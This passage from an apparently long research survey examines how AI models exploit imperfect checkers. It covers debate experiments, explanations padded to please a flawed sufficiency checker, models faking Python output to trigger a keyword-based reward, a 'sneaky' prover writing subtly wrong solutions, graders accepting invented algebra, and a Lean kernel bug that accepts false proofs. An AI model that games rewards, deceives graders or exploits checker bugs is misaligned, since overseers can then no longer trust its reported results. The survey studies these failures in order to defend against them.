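| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three successful pairs, the judge endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones at about the same rate as before. The critic in these pairs was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections for itself. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling them apart. The judge also did much less checking of its own once it had the critic's opinion, and summarized that opinion instead. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too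 few to establish a general rule.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to follow the theory more closely by training small language models to play prover-estimator debate on reading-comprehension questions. The prover and estimator were separate copies of a model with 1 billion parameters, and Guan and Hou also tried versions with 3 and 8 billion. A stronger model took the place of the human judge. After each batch of debates, they adjusted the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's rulings, and after every fifth batch they also trained the prover.

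Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover behaved almost the same as the original model. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to one half throughout. Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training can teach, and argue that scale alone does not explain it. Their experiment can't separate these explanations, because the models couldn't produce sensible decompositions even before training, and training the largest for 120 steps took four days. They didn't test any obfuscated arguments, so it is still unknown whether the protocol can handle them.

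### When the search finds nothing

A critic's failure to find a flaw supports an argument only to the extent that the critic would have found a flaw if there were one. Suppose a reader gives an argument a 20% chance of having a hidden flaw, and the critic never raises false objections. If the critic finds 80% of such flaws and reports none, the probability of a flaw falls to 0.04/0.84, or about 5%. If it finds only 10% of them, the probability falls to about 18%. When an argument is well obfuscated, the critic has almost no chance of finding the flaw, so the reader's estimate should stay at about 20% however long the critic searched.

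A critic's effort is a poor substitute for its success rate at finding flaws that exist. A long search for a counterexample to Euler's conjecture could have stopped just short of the smallest one. But even a short search that finds nothing is strong evidence against a flaw if the critic has reliably found similar ones before.

The number of arguments the advocate tries also matters. Suppose the reader now gives a 20% chance that the conclusion is false, and that any argument for a false conclusion contains a flaw, which the critic again finds 80% of the time. If the conclusion is false and the advocate privately tests ten separate arguments on the critic, at least one will survive 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, of the time. When the advocate submits a surviving argument, the reader's 20% therefore falls only to about 18%. To bring it down to 5%, the critic would have to find about 98% of the flaws. The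 reader must correct for hidden attempts here, just as when an advocate chooses what to show, and the correction grows as the advocate tries more arguments.

A critic could at least report more than whether it found an error. In one of their debate runs, Kenton and colleagues told a critic that found no error to direct the judge to the part most in need of checking. It was also told not to endorse the solution, since it might have missed something. This makes the critic more like the estimator in prover-estimator debate, which can express doubt without locating a mistake.

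The success rate itself has to come from cases where somebody knows the truth. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study training with a fixed automatic checker that accepts every correct answer and possibly some wrong ones. They prove that the complete record of such training, including every answer and verdict, has the same probability distribution whether or not any accepted answers are wrong, so no analysis of the record can reveal these errors. Finding them requires an independent audit of some accepted answers, and Moya and colleagues show that training can use the audit results to reduce errors without sacrificing correct answers. In the DeepMind baseline, the judge's scores kept rising as the solutions got worse, and the researchers could see this only because they had the correct answers.

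## Experiments that optimized explanations while measuring their true quality

Kenton and colleagues could use the known answers in their experiment to check whether a conclusion was right, but not whether the reasons given for it were the real ones. To measure how optimization affects the reasons given, researchers need a task in which they can also compute the real reasons.

### Computing the reasons for a decision

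In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built such a task from access policies, which determine whether a computer system allows or blocks a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool it uses, the destination of the data and the user's role. A policy is an ordered list of rules, and the first rule that matches the request determines the decision. The features can combine in 124,416 ways, few enough for a computer to work out the decision in every case.

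A set of features is sufficient for a decision if their values in the request guarantee that decision, whatever the other features are. A sufficient set is a minimal sufficient reason if no smaller part of it is sufficient. Suppose a policy blocks any request that sends passwords to a public website, and any request from an intern with prior violations. If an intern with prior violations tries to send passwords to a public website, the block has two minimal sufficient reasons: {passwords, public website} and {intern, prior violations}. Adding another feature, such as the tool, to either set leaves it sufficient but no longer minimal. A computer can find all minimal sufficient reasons by checking the 1,024 subsets of the ten features.

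In the experiment, a language model sees the policy, the request and the decision, and writes a few sentences explaining the decision. A program picks out the features that the explanation cites, and the exact reward combines two measures:

- Precision is the share of the cited features that belong to at least one minimal sufficient reason.
- Recall is the share of a minimal sufficient reason that the explanation covers, taking whichever reason it covers best.

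The reward is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. An explanation that cites only the passwords and the public website scores 1. One that cites all ten features has a recall of 1 but a precision of 4/10, so it scores 0.57.

### Padding

Arunkumar and colleagues trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model against the exact reward and against seven kinds of flawed checker. At each of 150 steps, the model wrote eight explanations of one decision, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely. The exact checker also scored every explanation in the flawed runs, but its scores did not affect training. All copies started with a true quality of 0.731 on 96 decisions from policies held out of training.

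One flawed checker measured only sufficiency, or how close the cited features came to determining the decision. In one run, its score reached 0.940 while true quality fell to 0.667. In a second run, true quality fell to 0.639. Training on the exact reward raised true quality to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another, an average of 0.871.

Under the sufficiency checker, the model learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. Late in training, it cited eight features to explain why a policy had blocked an email, though only three mattered. The sufficiency checker gave full marks because those three settled the decision, but the true score was 0.55 because precision was only 3/8. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, whereas it fell to about 4 under the exact reward. The explanations did not get longer, so a developer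 who monitored only their length would have missed the change.

A padded explanation, like a selection of terms from a sum, can consist entirely of true statements. The selection misleads by omission, while padding hides the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. Christiano and colleagues want irrelevant arguments to leave an estimate unchanged. The sufficiency checker behaved similarly, because adding features made no difference once the decision was settled. It therefore didn't penalize extra features, and citing everything was safer for the model than working out which ones mattered. Surprise accounting penalizes each computation, so it would discourage padding much as the precision term does in the exact reward.

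### Auditing a checker before training

Before any training, the researchers also tested each checker on explanations they had constructed. For each of 60 requests, they prepared a faithful explanation, an incomplete one, a padded one, one that stated only the decision, one that stated the wrong decision, and one that cited only irrelevant features. Selection error is the probability that the checker prefers the worse of two explanations that differ in true quality, with ties counting as half.

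In the earlier example, an explanation that cites only the passwords has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, for a true score of 0.67, compared with 0.57 for citing all ten features. The sufficiency checker instead favors citing all ten, because together they determine the decision, while the passwords alone don't.

The table gives each checker's selection error, the direction of its average error, and the true quality after training. Where two quality figures appear, they come from separate runs.

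| Checker | Selection error | Scores on average | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | correct | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency only | 0.209 | too high | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | too high | 0.692 |
| Stated decision only | 0.453 | too high | 0.714 |
| Misreads 5% of features | 0.080 | too low | 0.821 |
| Misreads 15% of features | 0.192 | too low | 0.678, 0.648 |
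| Misreads 30% of features | 0.351 | too low | 0.641 |
| Policy copy with a rule missing | 0.066 | too low | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Treats related features as one | 0.036 | too high | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model finds cited features | 0.090 | too low | 0.865 |

The checker with a missing rule scored explanations far too low, yet training on its scores worked about as well as training on the exact reward. The model learns only from comparisons within each group of eight explanations, so an error that lowers all eight scores equally has no effect. Wahi (2026) makes the same point in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* about a checker that adds a constant to every score.

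The checker that looked only at the stated decision failed instead because it gave all eight explanations the same score in 137 of the 150 steps, which left the model nothing to learn from in those steps. The checker that misread 15% of features lowered true quality about as much as the sufficiency checker did, but its own score also fell, which would have warned a developer.

Arunkumar and colleagues summarized the thirteen flawed runs in a formula:

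loss of true quality ≈ β × selection error × share of steps in which the eight scores differed

The constant β is 1.81 for checkers that score too high and 0.77 for those that score too low. In the first sufficiency run, the scores differed in 54.7% of steps, so the formula gives a loss of 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or about 0.21. The actual loss, relative to the exact runs' average of 0.871, was 0.20. However, the researchers fitted the formula after seeing these results.

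When the researchers rewrote the training program for other hardware and repeated the experiment in eight configurations, the constants did not hold. The sufficiency checker lowered true quality in all ten comparisons, and by more than two standard errors in seven. But the losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original runs. The researchers tested whether the number of trainable parameters, numerical precision or amount of training explained the gap, and none did. Checkers that scored too high still did more damage for a given selection error, but the researchers could not use the audit to predict how much.

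A test on real policies showed a limit of the exact reward. The model that had learned to pad received the highest average score, 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the models trained on the exact reward. These differences could be due to chance, but the model was clearly still padding, and citing nearly every feature lowered its precision only slightly in this test. A computer can calculate the reward exactly, but the researchers still chose the formula that defines a good explanation.

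### Choosing the best of N candidates

A simpler way to vary the strength of optimization is to generate N candidates and keep the one the checker scores highest. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold-standard" reward model, a program that rates answers, in place of human judgement, and optimized answers against a second reward model. Beyond some point, further optimization lowered the gold-standard rating. The paper introduced the curves that researchers now use to show this effect. However, its gold standard was also a learned model, with errors of its own.

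Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, measured such a curve against an exact standard. In each of 60 tasks, they hid a program made of four operations on whole numbers, drawn from six: add 1, subtract 1, double, triple, change the sign and square. A candidate program's true quality was the share of eight test inputs on which its output matched the hidden program's. The exact checker measured this by running each candidate. The learned checker estimated it without running the candidate, using a linear regression that added up points for each operation, each adjacent pair of operations and the program's length. For each task, the researchers fitted the regression to 1,000 random programs of known quality.

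Adding a change of sign to the end of a correct program makes every nonzero output wrong, but its score from the regression changes only by the fixed amounts for one more operation, one more pair and the extra length.

A random program had an average quality of 0.079. With the exact checker, quality rose steadily to 0.831 at N = 2,048. With the learned checker, it peaked near N = 512 and fell to 0.104 at N = 2,048, while the checker's own score kept rising. The result was still slightly better than a random program, but the search had wasted nearly all its effort:

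| Candidates (N) | Quality with the learned checker, as a share of quality with the exact one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 16 | 64% |
| 128 | 40% |
| 512 | 31% |
| 2,048 | 13% |

Selecting with an inaccurate checker does not by itself make quality fall. Suppose the checker's scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. The highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the chosen candidate's true quality is on average half that, or 0.77. Adding more candidates keeps raising this average, but by less each time. For quality to fall, the checker's errors have to be worse among the highest-scoring candidates.

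In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) used 60,000 responses to one prompt to build a checker that agreed with the true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. If the unreliable region is the top 5%, a random response has a 5% chance of falling there, compared with 40% for the best of ten and 92% for the best of 50. A checker that is accurate for 95% of ordinary responses can therefore be unreliable for nearly all selected ones when each is the best of 50. Khalaf and colleagues improved the results by sometimes passing over the top-scoring response, but they needed true rewards for a sample of responses to decide how often to do so.

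Reddy and Karmakar's larger test did not reproduce the collapse. It used ten operations, about ten billion possible programs and 120 tasks. With a regression as the checker, quality levelled off, at 0.191 for N = 256 and 0.184 for N = 4,096, a difference that could be due to chance. With a stronger learned checker, quality rose to 0.357 at N = 4,096, which was still only 59% of the quality reached with the exact checker. Nobody knows whether it would fall at a larger N.

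In another experiment, Reddy and Karmakar had Claude Haiku 4.5 write at least 32 solutions to each programming problem in a set. Two models judged the solutions without running them. When the weaker judge, also Claude Haiku 4.5, chose among 32 solutions instead of two, the quality of its choices fell from 84% to 73% of the best available. For the stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figure fell from 86% to 82%, a drop that could be due to chance.

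The researchers also asked a model to write subtly wrong code that would persuade the judge, but it mostly wrote code that worked. They did find misleading solutions among the ordinary ones. On 13% of the problems where quality varied, the weaker judge gave 0.8 or more to a solution whose true score was 0.2 or less. A search for high scores could pick these solutions even though nobody had tried to deceive the judge.

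### Errors the optimizer can reach

Selection is limited to what a model already produces, but training can make a rare behaviour common. During training, whether a checker's error does harm depends on what the model has to do to benefit from it.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Their checker accepted correct answers, but also any answer containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to start with it and still mostly calculated correctly, so accuracy rose but levelled off below what training with an exact checker achieved. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something like Python code and then invent its output, and accuracy fell to nearly zero. The checker's initial error rate did not predict the outcome, since accuracy could collapse even when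 the checker accepted very few wrong answers at first.

Random errors did much less harm. When Egashira and colleagues reversed verdicts at random, training was slower but reached a similar accuracy. A model can't learn to trigger random errors. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model trained on school mathematics problems reached 51.6% accuracy when the checker reversed 10% of its verdicts, and 51.7% when it reversed none. But when the checker checked only the format of answers, 97% of answers had the right format, and two runs achieved only 30% and 16% of the accuracy gain from exact training.

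Random errors did more harm in the original access-policy runs because they affected each feature separately. With ten features and a 15% chance of misreading each, the checker misread at least one feature in about 80% of explanations.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that a checker's errors barely affect training if they concern outputs the model is initially very unlikely to produce. For the guarantee to hold over a longer run, those outputs must be exponentially rarer. The paper also shows that some errors help. If a model often produces mediocre answers, a checker that scores them too low can keep it from getting stuck producing them.

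Whether a flawed checker looks harmless or disastrous can depend on how researchers measured correctness. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that training is robust to erroneous rewards, but it measures correctness with a stronger checker, so it would miss errors that both checkers share. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded a model for citations, legal jargon and length, and its accuracy on yes-or-no legal questions fell from 50% to 7%. Most of that drop came from missing answers, because the model's responses grew until they reached a limit of 256 tokens (short pieces of text), which usually cut off the final line where the answer belonged. About two thirds of the roughly 35 answers it did give were right.

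### Arguments whose truth nobody can compute

Auditing selection error requires an exact checker, which researchers don't have for heuristic arguments about a large neural network. Even for access policies, the computation grows quickly, since ten features have 1,024 subsets and forty have about a trillion. Researchers could audit a heuristic estimator on small systems whose behaviour they can compute, then rely on it for large ones. The access-policy audit gave similar results on real policies, where the sufficiency checker's selection error was 0.165, compared with 0.208 in the original audit. This shows that the audit carries over to other policies, but the comparison didn't test larger systems. The real policies were smaller than the artificial ones, with at most 3,456 possible requests each.

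An audit also covers only the kinds of explanation that someone thought to include. Arunkumar and colleagues' set contained padded explanations, so the audit could reveal that the sufficiency checker favoured them. It would have missed an exploit that nobody had anticipated.

Experiments on small models may understate the danger. In one replication, the smaller model Phi-3.5-mini lost only 0.017 in true quality under the sufficiency checker, but it lost 0.087 after more preparatory training. This suggests that a model has to be capable enough to exploit a checker's error, although a similar change made little difference to the main model. A more capable optimizer could also produce arguments that smaller ones almost never produce, and so exploit errors in the checker that had been harmless.

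If researchers can establish the truth in some cases, they can correct a checker during training. Moya and colleagues trained a model to replace digits according to a rule, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results in training, 95.2% were correct.

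Reddy and Karmakar obtained a smaller improvement in a single set of training runs on programming problems. With a fixed learned checker, true quality peaked at 0.617 and then fell to 0.063. When they ran 10% of the programs and used the results to update the checker every 25 steps, true quality ended at 0.397, compared with 0.460 when they ran every program. It ended at 0.288 when they updated the checker with a language model's verdicts instead of test results.

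Researchers can check a heuristic argument by measuring the quantity it estimates, just as they can check a program by running it. They can do this for a network's common behaviours, but not for the rare failures that are the main reason for wanting such arguments.

Arunkumar and colleagues recommend choosing a checker that scores too low over one that scores too high. That advice works for a score of how good an explanation is, but a heuristic estimator estimates a quantity. By linearity, if it underestimates a network's chance of failure, it overestimates the network's chance of working by the same amount. Someone therefore has to decide, for each quantity, which error would be worse.

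## Mathematical proofs written to satisfy an AI grader

A computer can check a mathematical proof exactly if the proof is in a formal language such as Lean, but a person or an AI model has to grade a proof in ordinary prose. AI companies now search for both kinds of proof on a large scale, so mathematics allows a direct comparison between an exact checker and a fallible one.

### Helpful and misleading provers

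In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied fallible graders on grade-school math problems with known answers. They first trained a model only to get the answers right. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew long and hard to follow, and human graders with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

The researchers then trained the model, called the prover, against a much smaller model called the verifier. The verifier learned from labelled examples to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. The prover received the highest reward for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when it was in its helpful role, and for wrong solutions that did so when it was in its "sneaky" role. Each round began with a fresh verifier, trained partly on solutions from earlier provers.

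Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the rewards did not depend on human verdicts. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose flaws changed from several obvious mistakes to subtle ones, such as translating words into the wrong equation. This drop in accuracy comes from a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues describe as potentially flawed, and people still judged a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions correctly.

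The prover learned to be convincing in both roles, and the known answers determined whether what it argued for was true. The researchers also trained new provers only to convince a verifier that had finished training. Verifiers trained with a thousandth of the prover's computing power remained exploitable until the last of five rounds. Those trained with a hundredth withstood the attacks after the first round, at least for the 8,000 training steps the researchers tried.

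### A grader for the grader

Many proof problems have no final answer to check, and a model can reach a right answer by wrong reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company DeepSeek therefore trained a model to write prose proofs for a grader that assesses the reasoning.

Training began with the grader. Mathematicians scored a sample of AI-written proofs, giving 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to one with minor errors or omissions, and 0 to one with a fatal flaw. The grader learned to list the problems in a proof and then score it, and its reward was higher the closer its score was to the mathematicians' score.

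The grader could still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right score and justifying it with made-up flaws. To prevent this, the researchers trained a second grader on experts' ratings of the first one's criticisms. The second grader checks whether the alleged flaws exist and whether they justify the score. The researchers multiplied the first grader's reward by the second grader's rating, so a correct score with worthless reasons earned nothing. The average rating of the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, these ratings came from the second grader, and the first grader was being trained to raise them.

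The third component, the generator, writes the proofs. It also has to assess its own work, and its reward is

0.76 × (the grader's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (the quality of the self-assessment).

If the grader gives a proof 0.5, the generator receives 0.38 for the proof itself. It can receive another 0.24 for accurately describing the flaws, for a total of 0.62, but at most 0.12 for declaring the proof perfect, for a total of 0.50. The generator therefore gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, provided that the grader has found the flaw.

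As the generator improves, its mistakes become harder to find, and the grader must be trained on new examples. Shao and colleagues obtained them by having the grader analyse each new proof many times. If an analysis reported a flaw, the second grader assessed the report several times and took a majority vote. Each proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, or 1 if no analysis found a real flaw. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the human graders entirely.

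Repeated reading helps if each reading has a reasonable chance of catching the flaw. If the readings are independent and each has a 5% chance of catching it, 64 readings catch it about 96% of the time. If each has a one in 10,000 chance, they catch it only 0.6% of the time. The faulty proof would then almost always enter the training data with a score of 1, where it would train the grader to accept others like it.

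For the hardest competition problems, the model wrote 64 proofs, read each one 64 times and revised the best. It repeated this up to 16 times, or until a proof passed all 64 readings. Mathematicians then graded the proofs with the highest scores:

| Competition | Problems fully solved | Share of points |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad 2025 | 5 of 6 | 83.3% |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 | 73.8% |
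| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 | 98.3% |

The best human score on that Putnam competition was 90 out of 120, and the model scored 118. The grader's verdicts also stayed reliable under this much selection, which matters more for comparing checkers. The proofs of fully solved problems had passed all 64 readings, and on the other problems the model usually identified real flaws in its own work. But these were 24 competition problems with solutions short enough for people to find in a few hours. A long proof of an unsolved problem has many more places where an error could go unnoticed in every reading.

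### Wrong work that graders accept

Other AI graders have done much worse. One task in *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of AI grading on university mathematics, was to prove a false statement. Some models "proved" it by inventing algebraic facts, including one that contradicts a standard textbook example. Nearly every leading AI grader gave these proofs 0.9 out of 1, even though nobody had trained the models to fool those graders.

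*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) measured what happens after such training. A model learned to satisfy a grader that had no answer key, and the researchers then tried several ways of making the grading stricter:

| Defence | Wrong answers still accepted |
|---|---|
| Tell the grader to redo the calculation and reject if unsure | 72% |
| Use a stronger grader from the same family of models | 77% |
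| Use the lowest score from three graders of different families | 65% on average |

The third defence relies on different graders making different mistakes. In a related test, three graders accepted 44.5%, 60% and 25.7% of ordinary wrong programs. If their errors were independent, all three would accept the same wrong program about 7% of the time. The actual rate was 16.4%, because here too the errors had a shared cause that multiplying the probabilities does not account for.

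*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on such graders, reports that many lean towards accepting responses, though at least one rejected 39% of correct ones. It also describes a model trained against a grader that scored individual reasoning steps. When researchers reworded the model's responses, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared, which means much of the gain had come from the wording.

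Most of these measurements concern final answers and programs, which a computer can check. Errors in prose proofs are harder to count because a person has to find them, and a proof can be wrong even when its theorem is true.

### The October 2026 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by Imperial College London mathematician Kevin Buzzard. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two took from it. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof.

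None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code, as Xena notes, so Lean had never checked the faulty step. Accounts differ on how the error was found. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites an internal audit.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable. But he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, and worries about the proofs that Lean had not checked, which were more than half of the total. According to Infobae, he wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve.

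The number of problems a model fails to solve affects how far its accepted prose proofs can be trusted. Suppose a model attempts 4,000 problems and writes correct proofs for 400. If a grader accepts all 400 and 5% of the 3,600 wrong proofs, 180 of the 580 accepted proofs, or 31%, are wrong. If the model had attempted only the 400 problems it could solve, none of the accepted proofs would be wrong. A reader who sees only the accepted proofs can't tell these situations apart.

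A sound proof assistant will not accept a false statement, however many proofs an optimizer tries, because a false statement has no valid proof. Lean reduces a proof to elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic.

### Bugs in the checker

The kernel is still software, and a search could find a bug in it. Lean's July 2026 release notes (Lean, 2026) describe a bug that let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, including false ones. A separate checker called nanoda did not have this bug. But Ramana Kumar, who discovered the kernel bug, showed that a single proof could exploit both it and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

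Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. Checking a proof with two versions therefore protects well against accidents, since a proof written in good faith is unlikely to trigger two unrelated bugs by chance, but it protects less against a deliberate search for proofs that exploit both.

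People can look for signs of this kind of cheating without following the mathematics. Anthropic's Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's last theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* describes how Buzzard had an AI agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof. The agent flagged roughly 100 lines, few enough for a person to inspect.

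The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed similar checks. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, dozens of people compiled the code, every available kernel accepted it, and it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. The statement was a one-line definition already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, so the prover could not choose a more convenient one.

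### Proving the intended statement

The choice of statement matters because Lean checks a proof only against the statement in the code. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's last theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake is harmless in one respect, because Lean will reject any proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If the code required a, b and c to be odd, the theorem would be true but trivial, since the sum of two odd numbers is even. An optimizer that could choose its own statement, and whose reward depended only on whether Lean accepted the proof, would favour versions like this.

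*Magenta* (2026) presents a system in which a language model translates problems into Lean, and a second model compares the translation with the original. Comparing two statements is usually easier than grading a long proof, but the second model can still make mistakes, so the system's overall guarantee is weaker than Lean's.

Large definitions make the comparison harder. The company Axiom formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of these carefully, and he considers the proof's existence the best evidence that they are correct. A wrong definition would probably leave a group off the list and make the theorem false.

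Of 290 results in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript gives a prose proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary. OpenAI had not said that the code covered the main results.

People can also disagree about whether a formally proved statement answers the original question. OpenAI announced on October 26 that it had proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, part of a prize problem in mathematical physics, and the Lean proof came out later. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues that this is not the existence result the prize requires, an objection that would stand even if the Lean code were correct. The official problem description excludes proofs of "weak existence"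 unless they also establish further properties of the theory, and Woit says OpenAI's proof does not establish them.

A valid formal proof also does not show that the prose proof accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a faulty argument about the polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 into Lean. The argument used the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct one is (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, so checking the translation in Lean did not reveal the error in the original.

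They found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The model proved that solutions to these equations can break down in finite time, and Lean verified the proof. But the written paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean theorem uses five. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem therefore holds, but someone who wants to know why cannot rely on the prose just because Lean accepted the code.

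### Proofs about neural networks

A formal proof that a neural network is safe would be just as immune to selection. But ARC doesn't expect proofs of interesting properties of large networks, because a proof has to rule out every interaction that could make its conclusion false, as with the curve-detecting neuron.

Suppose the 10,000 terms of ±0.01 from the earlier sum are signals entering one unit of the network. Their total is typically within about 1 of zero, but a proof that doesn't track how the signs are related can guarantee only that it lies between −100 and +100. If each layer made the guarantee 100 times looser, it would be a million times too loose after three layers.

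A tighter proof has to establish which signals can occur together. A ReLU unit either passes a signal on or outputs zero, so a layer of 1,000 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of active and inactive units. Mathematicians avoid checking every case by finding structure that covers many cases at once, but trained weights may have no compact structure for a proof to use. Even for a very small network, Gross, Agrawal, Chan and others had to choose between short proofs and tight bounds.

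Those who still demand proof can argue that search exploits every other kind of checker. An AI grader may perform well until a model trains against it, and the heuristic estimator that ARC wants does not yet exist. *JURY-RL* (2026) applies this reasoning to training by having models vote on an answer but using a Lean proof, rather than an AI grader's opinion, to determine the reward. A safety claim about a powerful system would attract at least as much optimization as a mathematics problem, and its errors would do more harm.

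They can also argue that ARC's pessimism dates from a time when formal proofs took enormous human effort. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a post on mathematician John D. Cook's blog, estimates that formalizing OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper would take 132,800 hours of human work. The estimate uses a rule of thumb of forty hours per page of an undergraduate textbook and assumes that a research page takes twenty times as long. OpenAI formalized the proof in 17 hours. The first figure is human labour and the second is the running time of an unstated number of computers, but the saving is still very large. The 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis also shows that a proof can be useful without anyone reading it.

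Their best argument may be that developers can choose what to build. Unlike mathematicians, who have to take the primes as they are, developers could train networks that are easier to prove things about. They could also leave the network unanalysed and prove that a small program around it blocks certain actions, whatever the network outputs. If they had no proof, they would have to redesign the system instead of asking others to trust an estimate.

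This works best for properties that people can define precisely. Engineers can state formally that a program never sends a payment above a fixed limit, but nobody has a comparable definition of never misleading a user. ARC's approach has the same difficulty, since a heuristic estimator also needs a formal expression for the quantity it estimates.

The recent successes in mathematics are also a selected sample. OpenAI's model failed on thousands of problems, and the published proofs show only that a search can find proofs for some hard questions. A network's chance of a rare failure may depend on billions of weights in a way that no feasible proof can account for, even if searching for one takes little compute.

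Partial proofs could still help, since an estimator that respects proofs stays within any proved bound. But if the best available proof showed that a network fails on at most 1% of inputs, selected arguments could move the estimate anywhere between zero and 1%, which is between zero and ten million failures for a system that handles a billion requests.

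## Explanations fitted to a neural network as it trains

ARC hopes to avoid the effort that proof requires by fitting an explanation to a network, much as training fits the network to its data. An explanation of a network is a heuristic argument, possibly as large as the network, that an estimator uses to derive the network's behaviour. Gradient descent would produce the explanation in a formal language that nobody reads, so its contents would depend on how researchers scored it.

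### The fitting procedure

The Alignment Research Center outlines three steps:

1. Researchers set up a generic explanation with free parameters. It might be a statistical model of the network's internal activity, with adjustable numbers for how strongly its units vary together.
2. Gradient descent adjusts these parameters to minimize a loss, a number that is lower for better explanations. This happens while the network itself is training.
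3. A heuristic estimator uses the finished explanation to answer questions about the network.

One reason to fit the explanation during training is that the finished weights may be unreadable. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that studying its code reveals nothing useful beyond what running it would. The Alignment Research Center expects that if a network's weights were scrambled this way, analysing them after training would be hopeless. It plans to record each new piece of structure as training adds it.

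Tracking the training also shows how the network was selected. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) considers a training process that tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. Nothing in that network's structure accounts for the high output, but an algorithm that tracked the search could record in the explanation that it was due to chance.

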